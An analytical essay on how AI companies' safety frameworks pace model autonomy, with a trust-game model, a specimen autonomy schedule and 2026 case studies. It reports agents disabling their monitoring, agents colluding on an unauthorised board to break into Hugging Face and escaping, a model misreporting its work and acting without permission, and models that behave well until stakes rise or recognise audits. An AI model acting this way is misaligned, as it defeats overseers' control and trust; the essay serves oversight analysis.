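Outsiders can tell that an AI company has skipped a step only if the company wrote down the steps. The nearest thing to such a plan is a safety framework, a company's published rules on which safeguards or tests must precede more capable or more autonomous systems. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. All three mostly set conditions on a model's capabilities and release. They contain much less about the autonomy a company may give a model, so anyone who wants a schedule for that has to write most of it.

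### What to measure

A company can work out the stake from the agent's access, the time between checks and the number of copies. If each copy can spend $500 an hour, a person checks the accounts every four hours, and 50 copies run at once, the stake is $100,000.

The stake depends on what an agent has access to, regardless of its instructions. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). The agents could do this only because they already had the access, so the stake was high before they acted. If an agent can switch off its monitor, the company should work out the stake as if there were no monitor.

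Being able to stop the system quickly lowers the stake only once somebody has noticed a problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. That speed makes little difference if staff take six hours to notice a problem.

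Of the three companies, Anthropic comes closest to gating autonomy itself. One threshold in its policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge. A company could cross it by giving an existing model more access. But the consequences are mild. Anthropic promises to describe the risk in its public reports. It also recommends that developers make a strong argument that such systems won't carry out sabotage, and it expects to make that argument itself but doesn't guarantee it.

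Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release once a model has "High" capability in an area such as cyberattacks, and during development once it reaches "Critical". Autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself and keeps itself running, is only a research category, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. But autonomy is part of the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that the company's Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Critical threshold concerns what a model could do alone and leaves open how much OpenAI lets it do.

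Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, also uses capability levels, including one for reasoning well enough to undermine human control. It applies safety reviews before release and also before large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced levels for AI research.

Restricting only the release of AI models leaves much of the risk unaddressed. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Such a pause keeps new models away from customers but doesn't by itself limit what they may do inside the company. In its policy, Anthropic places the near-term danger of sabotage mainly inside AI companies, where a system could interfere with the training of its successors.

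### How large each step should be

The frameworks don't set a step size for autonomy. In the running example, the stake can rise by 5.6% a period, but each permission is granted whole, and letting an agent publish its own changes might multiply its stake by ten at once.

The principal can make up for a large step by waiting longer before it. Suppose she holds the stake at α for n periods and then multiplies it by R. A bad agent prefers to betray at once if

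αx ≥ α(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) + δⁿRαx.

With x = 20 and δ = 0.9, this becomes δⁿ ≤ 1/(2R − 1), which gives the following waits:

| The step multiplies the stake by | Periods to wait first |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 28 |
| 100 | 51 |

Raising the stake from 0.01 to its full level takes 51 periods with a single jump, 56 with two tenfold steps and 86 with steady rises of 5.6%. The single jump is the fastest, but the principal earns almost nothing until it comes. She also goes straight from trivial tasks to the most dangerous ones, so she never sees the honest mistakes a system makes at medium stakes.

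Companies are working on the pace of AI development, which is separate from the pace at which a system is given autonomy. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better and better AI systems. A company could comply with such a limit and still give its current model every available permission in a single day.

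### What the gate should test

A test that catches bad systems shortens the wait before the stake can be raised. If a bad system passes with probability e, multiplying the stake by R requires only as long a wait as multiplying it by e × R would without a test. A tenfold increase requires 28 periods without a test. A test that catches half of all bad systems reduces this to 21, the wait for a fivefold increase, and one that catches nine in ten reduces it to a single period.

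OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which auditors try to bring out bad behaviour. Fixed tests are the easiest to repeat and probably the easiest for a system to recognise. Monitoring at low stakes produces little more than a clean record. Adversarial auditing should therefore count the most.

To estimate e, a company can deliberately train some models to misbehave and count how many pass. These models may be easier to catch than ones that turned out bad by accident, so the estimate will probably be too low. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* draws on related evidence from the company's experience with training processes designed to be adversarial. The report also lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

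A gate also has to be clear enough for people to agree on whether a system has passed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met if AI doubles the rate of AI progress, which the company admits has been hard to define. According to the company filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it had observed. METR, which evaluates AI models, had just reviewed Anthropic's August report with access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

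If well-informed people can disagree like this, the schedule has to specify what happens while the disagreement is unresolved. The safest rule is to count a doubtful result as a failure, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the higher stake. Similarly, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The same requirement would make sense before a large increase in permissions.

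### Who may waive the gate

Each of the three companies wants to use its models, and its own staff decide whether a model has passed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board's members. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, which the leadership may reject. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to internal governance bodies.

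Some of these people may be very cautious, but the principal is still in charge of enforcing her own limits. A schedule for autonomy should give the power to waive a test to someone who gains nothing from the higher stake and whom the head of the product can't fire.

A principal can get past a vague gate without waiving it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, criticizes the sections on safeguards for generally not specifying a level of assurance, which makes the framework a weak commitment. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026.

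A company can also get past a gate by rewriting it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to warn anyone outside before then. At OpenAI, changes to the Preparedness Framework go through the same process as other safety decisions, so the leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI also has a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a risk tier for loss of control. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company's heads of safety and security and its top lawyer are among those who can propose changes to the newer framework.

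Companies need to be able to amend these documents because tests go out of date quickly, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes plans for regular updates among the features that such policies share. But a bad system that expects an amendment to loosen the schedule will wait for it. The principal can avoid this by letting changes that tighten the schedule take effect at once, and letting changes that loosen it take effect only after the wait that the larger step would have required anyway.

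The frameworks also differ in what they allow when a rival is careless. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version was looser. In it, the company said that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols.

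Anthropic has no equivalent list of conditions for lowering safeguards. When it cites high risk across the industry to help justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, although it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

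A clause like OpenAI's makes some sense for misuse, because refusing to help with a cyberattack protects people less if anyone can already get the same help from a rival's model. It makes very little sense for autonomy. A rival's carelessness is no evidence of whether a company's own system would betray it, so the schedule for autonomy shouldn't have such a clause.

### What sends the schedule back a step

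These documents mostly cover moving forward, not stepping back. Anthropic's closest provision for stepping back is that it must track and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, and try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. OpenAI did step back in August 2026, after its agents had broken into other companies' systems and early tests suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes stronger security and monitoring for its research. eWeek reports that the company also tightened permissions and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

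It's better to write down the triggers for a review in advance, because after an incident someone will probably think it was a fluke. Misconduct is an obvious trigger. A monitoring failure should be another, since a week without incidents isn't evidence of good behavior if nobody was watching. The principal needn't punish the system for the failure, but that week shouldn't count towards the next step. New tools should also trigger a review. Blockport reports that OpenAI has to revise its reports on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, and the principal can re-estimate the stake after the same events.

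If the system tried to deceive the principal or to disable a safeguard, she should cut the stake to the lowest step or shut the system down. If she only has a suspicion, a cut that is too deep or too long can backfire. In the running example, a good agent with x = 8 that sees a cut coming will still cooperate if she halves the stake for up to five periods or suspends it for up to two. If it expects a longer cut, it does better by betraying her while the stake is still high. She should therefore make the cut before announcing it.

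### When a new model takes over

In its August report, Anthropic treats experience with its earlier models as evidence that the new ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It also warns that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Both points are reasonable, and together they suggest that part of a model's track record should count toward its successor's.

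Take the earlier example in which a third of agents are good and the schedule lasts 83 units of time. A model with a clean record of 40 units is about 95% likely to be good, and its stake is about 0.95. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the next model shares its disposition, and that otherwise the principal knows no more about the new model than she did about the old one at the start. The new model is then good with probability

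0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.33 ≈ 0.83,

and its stake should be about 0.81. The schedule reaches that level at around time 25, so the change of model costs about 15 units of progress, compared with 40 for a full reset. This is only a rough guide, because a successor with a new disposition might be more tempted than any bad agent still left at time 25.

Frequent releases make resets expensive. If a new model arrives every 10 units and each starts from the beginning, the stake climbs from 0.30 to 0.52 and then falls back, over and over. With the 80% resemblance, it eventually settles into a cycle between about 0.77 and 0.89. In neither case does it ever reach 1. (All of this assumes that the old record was informative. If bad systems were simply waiting, there is nothing to inherit.)

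But the principal can let the old model keep its job and its autonomy while the new one works its way up. With a reset, she then loses the difference in quality between the two models during that time, which may be considerable when models improve as fast as they do now.

She also has to decide what counts as a new model. Anthropic promised a report on sabotage risk for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a research threshold (Anthropic, 2026). Capability is a sensible trigger for that report but less useful for deciding how much of the previous model's record to carry over. A model no more capable than the last one could still behave quite differently if the company trained it in a new way. Repeating the tests after any change in training takes little time compared with repeating the wait.

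### Users who set their own limits

Users and client firms are principals too, alongside the company. They decide for themselves what to approve, and they relax their oversight as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that experienced users let Claude Code work with full automatic approval in more than 40% of sessions, roughly twice the share among new users. The longest 0.1% of stretches of work without human input nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

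Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. They seem to be replacing approval of each action with general supervision. This may be no less careful, and could even be an improvement, because users rarely refuse a request for permission. But supervision works only if the user is watching and understands what the agent is doing.

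A user's own experience is good evidence about clumsy mistakes, which turn up sooner or later in ordinary work, but poor evidence about whether a system is behaving well only until the stakes are higher. Few users have any reason to consider that possibility. Someone who switches to automatic approval after twenty good sessions has jumped ahead in the sense of the trust game, and a system trained on public discussion of coding agents may well have learned that people do this.

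The stake may be tiny for each user, but the company's stake is the sum over everyone who runs the same model. The company also sees far more than any user does. If one customer in ten thousand catches the agent hiding something, the agent still has a clean record with the other 9,999, and only the company can lower the limit for all of them.

So it makes sense for the company to set a ceiling on autonomy and let users choose any level up to it. The default matters as much as the ceiling, because many users never change their settings. Anthropic's switch to auto mode affected even users who had made no decision. A cautious company would keep the default one step below the ceiling, so that the first people to try the higher step are those who chose it.

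### A specimen schedule

The schedule below is for an imaginary company's coding agent. A stake of 1 stands for a possible loss of $1 million, and each period is a week. The company assumes that a bad system would have x = 20 and δ = 0.9, as in the running example.

| Step | What the agent can do | Longest run between checks | Largest possible loss | Stake | Shortest stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
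| 1 | Edit a copy of the code, with a person approving each change | 30 minutes | $10,000 | 0.01 | 14 weeks |
| 2 | Run tests and install software from an approved list | 2 hours | $50,000 | 0.05 | 11 weeks |
| 3 | Change the company's internal tools | 8 hours | $200,000 | 0.2 | 14 weeks |
| 4 | Publish changes to a tenth of customers | 1 day | $500,000 | 0.5 | 11 weeks |
| 5 | Publish changes to all customers | 1 week | $1 million | 1 | no limit |

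The loss covers all copies of the agent together, so the company can't run more of them without shortening the time between checks or reducing their access. No step lets the agent change its own permissions, its monitoring or the tests it has to pass.

Before each rise, auditors from outside the product team try to provoke misconduct, and a doubtful result counts as a failure. The lengths of the first two waits are based on the assumption that the auditors catch half of all bad systems. The last two are based on the assumption that they catch none, because a bad system that has already passed twice is more likely to be one that recognises audits. Nobody may shorten a wait. The auditors may replace a test that no longer works, but only with one that they expect to be at least as hard to pass.

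If the agent conceals an action or tampers with a safeguard, every copy goes back to step 1 at once. A week in which monitoring failed doesn't count. A new model starts one step below its predecessor and takes all the tests again, while the old model stays at its current step.

The whole climb takes 50 weeks. If the company releases a new model every four months, it will have two newer ones by the time the first reaches step 5. If it always used the newest model, it would never get past step 2, because a replacement would arrive before each model finished that step.

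The timetable also depends on numbers that nobody knows for a real system. If the bad system were a little more patient, with δ = 0.93, the same steps would take 94 weeks, but if the auditors could catch nine in ten bad systems at every gate, four weeks would be enough. A company in a hurry would therefore do better to spend its money on better audits than on arguing for shorter waits.

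## Judging whether AI companies have kept to their schedules

When a company gives its AI system more autonomy than it had planned, it will usually say that it has learned something since making the plan, and sometimes that is true. In the trust game, everyone knows the principal's plan, so anyone can see when she departs from it. But AI companies rewrite their plans as they go, and outsiders often have to work out afterwards what the plan was.

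### Five questions to ask

When a company changes its plan, it helps to ask what it had promised and to whom, what exactly changed, whether new evidence or a rival prompted the change, and what the company lost by making it.

Outsiders can tell whether a company has broken a promise only if the promise includes a limit, a date or a condition. OpenAI's *our principles* promises transparency about when, how and why the company's operating principles change. OpenAI could keep this promise and still abandon every limit it has set, as long as it was open about the changes and its reasons.

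It matters to whom a company makes its promise, because someone has to object if the company breaks it. Customers and investors mostly gain when a company moves faster, so a promise to them does little to bind it, just as a promise to the agent does little to bind the principal. Employees who worry about safety have more reason to object, as do people who would suffer the harm without sharing the profit.

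A company may make the change in stages, loosening a gate in one month and raising the stake several months later, when few people remember the old gate. The earlier date is then the one to look into.

A company went ahead because of its test results, rather than its rivals, only if the opposite results would have stopped it. Outsiders rarely know whether they would have, but the order of events helps, since a test result can't explain a decision made before it.

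A delay is better evidence that a company is serious about its schedule when the company loses more by delaying, because a company that only wants to look careful is less likely to accept a large loss. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be either kind. In a given situation, a serious company would hold a model back 80% of the time, whether the loss is small or large. A company that only wants to look careful would do so 60% of the time if the loss is small, but only 10% of the time if it is large. Seeing the company accept a small loss raises the outsider's estimate that it is serious from 50% to 57%, while seeing it accept a large loss raises the estimate to 89%.

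The answers point towards one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | What usually comes just before | What the company does | What would have changed its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | A dated test result or an incident | Raises, holds or cuts the stake, depending on the result | A different result |
| Jumping ahead | A rival's release, or a gate that is about to apply | Raises the stake early or loosens the gate | Less pressure |
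| Stalling | Nothing new | Holds the stake when it is due to rise | A deadline it could not move |

Companies also choose which cases outsiders hear about. They announce the models they hold back, but have little reason to announce when they could have held one back and didn't. A fair check would cover every gate a company reached, including those it passed without pausing.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

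In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made a definite public promise to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models outran its ability to put the matching safeguards in place. There was an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe. In the October 2024 version, the promise also depended partly on rivals, because Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

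In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first applied its stricter security standard, to Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. Loosening a requirement just before it takes effect is a typical sign of jumping ahead of schedule. The innocent explanation is that engineers found out what the standard demanded only when they tried to meet it. Internal notes would settle the matter if they showed the engineers saying so before anyone had set a release date.

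In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its unilateral commitment to pause with promises that depend on what competitors do. Its main reason was that the least careful developers would set the pace if it stopped alone. That is not evidence that AI systems had turned out safer than expected, and the change spared the company a possible loss. By the five questions, this looks like jumping ahead, because Anthropic loosened the condition for raising the stakes, whether or not it meant to raise them soon.

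The timing adds to the suspicion. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has since said Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February. Anthropic considered these models too dangerous to sell to everyone, so it gave up its promise to pause alone in the same month that it acquired its best reason yet to pause. The two events may be unrelated, because a policy like this takes a long time to rewrite. Anthropic also did hold the models back, even though its policy no longer contained the promise.

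The change can also be defended as learning. In 2023 Anthropic could hope that other companies and governments would soon adopt equally strict rules, and by 2026 it had seen how far they had gone. This evidence about other companies may justify giving up a promise that was always going to be hard to keep alone, but it doesn't justify a faster rise in autonomy, since rivals' policies don't change the growth limit.

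GovAI pointed out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit reaching a threshold. If admitting it no longer triggers an automatic pause, the company should admit it sooner. Anthropic's decision in November that it had met its threshold for automated research fits this prediction, though it is only one case. But such an admission now commits the company to less. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, the 2025 version required security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. Under the current version, whether Anthropic must delay depends on what its competitors have.

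The change is central to critics' case against the company. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cite the February decision. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should have done. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, some because they think it has pushed the whole industry towards self-improving AI.

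The critics are right that a checkable promise no longer exists. The accusation that Anthropic is racing is harder to judge, because judging it requires knowing how fast the company would have gone without its rivals.

On October 21, four weeks before the statement, Amodei gave his best-known reply, to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had criticised Anthropic's response to a backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic, including holding back Mythos, setting biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against the company, and playing a part in California's SB 53 safety law. He also conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's points better.

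The list is fair evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for caution. But Amodei chose the items himself, and they don't explain why Anthropic had to drop its promise. For a company that would have paused anyway, keeping the promise removes only the freedom to change its mind, which is what a commitment is meant to do. Mowshowitz gives a more mixed account, in which Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice. The last category matters when counting sacrifices, because a delay that a company couldn't avoid isn't evidence of restraint.

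### Claude Mythos and the four months

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. The company cited a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, checked the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Anthropic therefore had new evidence for the restriction, and an outside group has confirmed the more worrying part of it.

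On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Amodei describes the episode as a delay of about four months, counting from February, when Anthropic first had such models, to June, when stronger safeguards were ready.

The figure is roughly right for what it measures. If the models were ready on February 1, the wait was 4.2 months, and if they were ready on the last day of February, it was 3.3. General release came at most ten weeks after the April announcement. But every company takes some time between training a model and selling it. If Anthropic would have needed six weeks for ordinary testing and preparation anyway, it can attribute about two to three months of the wait to caution.

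That is still a substantial sacrifice. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months. His estimate can be partly checked, because Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's lead in that one skill lasted about eight months, and for roughly half that time it did not sell the model generally.

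Of all the cases here, this one looks most like a gate that worked. The company found a new danger, kept the stake low, built safeguards and then raised the stake. The public account leaves out whether Anthropic wrote down in April how good the safeguards had to be. If it did, and they met that standard in June, it raised the stake because of what it had learned. If it instead decided in June that the safeguards it had were good enough, it could just as well have been following the competition. A dated document with the required scores would show which happened.

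However, the restriction mainly guarded against people who might misuse the model. By watching how a small group of partners uses a model and how well its filters work, a company can learn a good deal about misuse but much less about whether the model itself is waiting for higher stakes. The Mythos delay does not prove that Anthropic would wait as long to find that out.

### OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face

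In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

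On August 18 OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI gave two reasons, the break-in and the early test results for Astra. Both were new evidence about its own systems, so the pause is what we would expect from a company that is learning.

Less reassuringly, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, even though that model's hacking ability had helped to cause the slowdown. The pause covered the training of future models, so OpenAI was still free to sell this one. Launching it within 24 days may have been safe if the safeguards for customers were ready, but the launch shows why anyone reporting a "pause" should always say what has stopped.

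Agents escaped again on the weekend of September 19. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the break-in proved insufficient. OpenAI paused training again, so it had presumably resumed at least some of it after the first pause. In hindsight, it resumed too early. It could have honestly misjudged the strength of the upgrades, or it could have been impatient. Which is true depends on how OpenAI tested the upgrades before it restarted. It made an honest mistake if it attacked its own defences as hard as it could and found nothing, but it was impatient if it installed the upgrades and restarted without testing them.

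The second pause seems to have been more thorough. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition is weak, because only OpenAI can say when it is confident. But OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, says that the company built offline environments, used its strongest models to attack them, and was resuming training with the stronger defences in place. The interruption lasted about a month. Testing defences with attacks by capable models is a much better basis for resuming than a month without incidents, though it would have been better still if someone outside the company had judged the results.

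A less flattering explanation for some of this caution is that OpenAI was short of computing power. In early September, heavy use of Astra caused a shortage, and the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes the shortage alongside a staff meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. A company that lacks the computers for a training run gives up little by postponing it. The pause should have ended when new capacity arrived if the shortage was the real reason for it, or when the tests came out well if the reason was safety. OpenAI's records of how it used its computers in October would show which explanation is right.

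### The halted GPT-6.1 and its successor

On September 28 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, gives the reasons, based on an interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it more often went ahead without asking permission, sometimes by using outside tools that might be unsafe.

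This is the clearest case of learning at either company. OpenAI had dated results from its own tests, the results concerned the very traits that matter for autonomy, and it gave up a planned launch because of them. A rival didn't make the decision any easier. According to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day, with faster output and a lower cost per task. (Anthropic also gave that mid-range model the hacking safeguards that it had previously kept for stronger ones.)

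The company, which has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, could still waste what it learned. In the trust game, an agent who fails the test is removed, but an AI company trains another version and tests that, which makes the test a weaker safeguard than it looks. Suppose a bad system passes one time in ten. If a company builds three bad versions in a row and releases the first one that passes, the chance of releasing a bad one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance is higher if the company trains each version to do better on the tests that the last one failed.

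Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford makes a similar point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He says that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the problem, and he asks for evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests. He welcomes the decision to halt the rollout but doesn't think such choices should depend only on a voluntary process. Another expert, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, notes that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

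Anyone judging GPT-6.2 should ask for its scores on honesty and on staying within its permissions, alongside those of GPT-6.1 and the model before that. The comparison should include new tests that OpenAI didn't use during training. If GPT-6.2 does better on the old tests but not on the new ones, OpenAI has learned little beyond how to pass its gate.

### Dots, from the costly plans to the $20 plan

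OpenAI's widest increase in autonomy in this period came from product releases, not training. In September it launched personal agents called Dots for subscribers on its more expensive plans, and on December 2 it opened them to people who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) describes agents that can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects.

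Even if each Dot has exactly the same permissions as in September, the stake rises with the number of users. Suppose the cheaper plan brings in ten times as many users. With weekly periods and the bad agent of the running example, the wait of nine to thirteen weeks between the two launches would justify multiplying the stake by about 1.8 to 2.5 without a test. To justify a tenfold rise even after thirteen weeks, OpenAI's tests would have to catch about three quarters of bad systems.

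OpenAI's published frameworks contain no schedule for how many people may hand their accounts to an agent, so the company did not break a promise, though this reflects the lack of a commitment more than good conduct. In September OpenAI lacked the computers to offer the product to everyone, so it may have started with a few expensive accounts for that reason rather than out of caution.

Fortune's headline mentions competition with Meta's agent, which suggests that OpenAI sped up because of a rival, and nothing OpenAI disclosed in the autumn about its agents' conduct was a reason to go faster. On the public evidence, OpenAI appears to have jumped ahead of its schedule. It could change that verdict by publishing how often a Dot on the expensive plans went beyond its instructions, how many of those cases the company detected, and what rate it had decided in September would be low enough. Even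 a very good rate wouldn't rule out a bad system that was behaving well until the wider release, which it could predict because companies so often start with a small group and then open a product to everyone.

### What the four laboratories said on September 12

On one Saturday in September, the heads of the four biggest American AI companies endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes an AI division, wrote that Amodei was right. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that the frontier needed pacing. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed working through.

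The three replies contained no limit, date or condition, so nobody could later show that Musk, Altman or Hassabis had broken his word. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, saw the weakness that night and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that otherwise their statements were an attempt at regulatory capture or an election stunt.

Both companies have since done some of what he asked. OpenAI paused training within two weeks, although it had little choice after a new escape. Altman also said in an interview released that Saturday that OpenAI would not go public this year because it had too much safety work to do, which is a real sacrifice if safety was the reason.

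Amodei's essay contained one promise that the public could check, which was to admit outside evaluators. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture were working inside Anthropic by the end of November, so Anthropic kept that promise within eleven weeks. Amodei also wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian regimes, chiefly China. A reader could therefore have predicted delays of weeks or months, which is what followed.

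### Whether training, release or both stopped in November

On November 30 Amodei published the second part of his essay and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. News reports that day disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. Eadicicco reported a pause in releases, while Lotz reported a delay in training. CyberScoop combined two separate decisions when it described a six-week delay to the release of the latest model.

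Amodei describes Anthropic holding back training, release and some internal use, each under its own condition. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his paragraph on training. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. CyberScoop quotes the passage on releases, in which Anthropic "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it can improve the filters that catch misuse. Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring.

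OpenAI's statement of the same day announced no new pause. It only looked back to the September pause. The holds of 2026 therefore line up like this:

| Company | What it held back | What it was waiting for | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | General release of Mythos-class models | Stronger safeguards against hacking | Released in June |
| OpenAI, from August 18 | Frontier training | Better security and monitoring | Paused again in September |
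| OpenAI, late September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Its own confidence in new safeguards | Resuming by October 23 |
| OpenAI, September 28 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Better honesty and respect for permissions | Dropped, with GPT-6.2 released later |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment | Due in January at the earliest |
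| Anthropic, announced in November | General release of new frontier models | Better filters against misuse | No date |
| Anthropic, announced in November | Full internal use of one model | More testing and stronger monitoring | No date |

None of these pauses reduced the autonomy of models already on sale. OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 subscribers two days after Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote about keeping people in control. The launch is consistent with their proposal, which limits how capable AI becomes but not how high the stakes are.

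### Six weeks without an incident

Amodei still calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Only Anthropic can know what it believes, so this condition is no easier to check than OpenAI's confidence. The six-week delay is much more concrete. According to Amodei, Anthropic delayed because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, not because of an incident or a credible concern about one.

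In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, so its decision to pause alone in November is a little odd. The delay may do a lot of good by giving the company time to protect its model from thieves. But a pause that nobody promised does nothing to screen AI systems. It comes too late to influence what bad systems did earlier, and if they regard it as a one-off, they will just wait six weeks longer.

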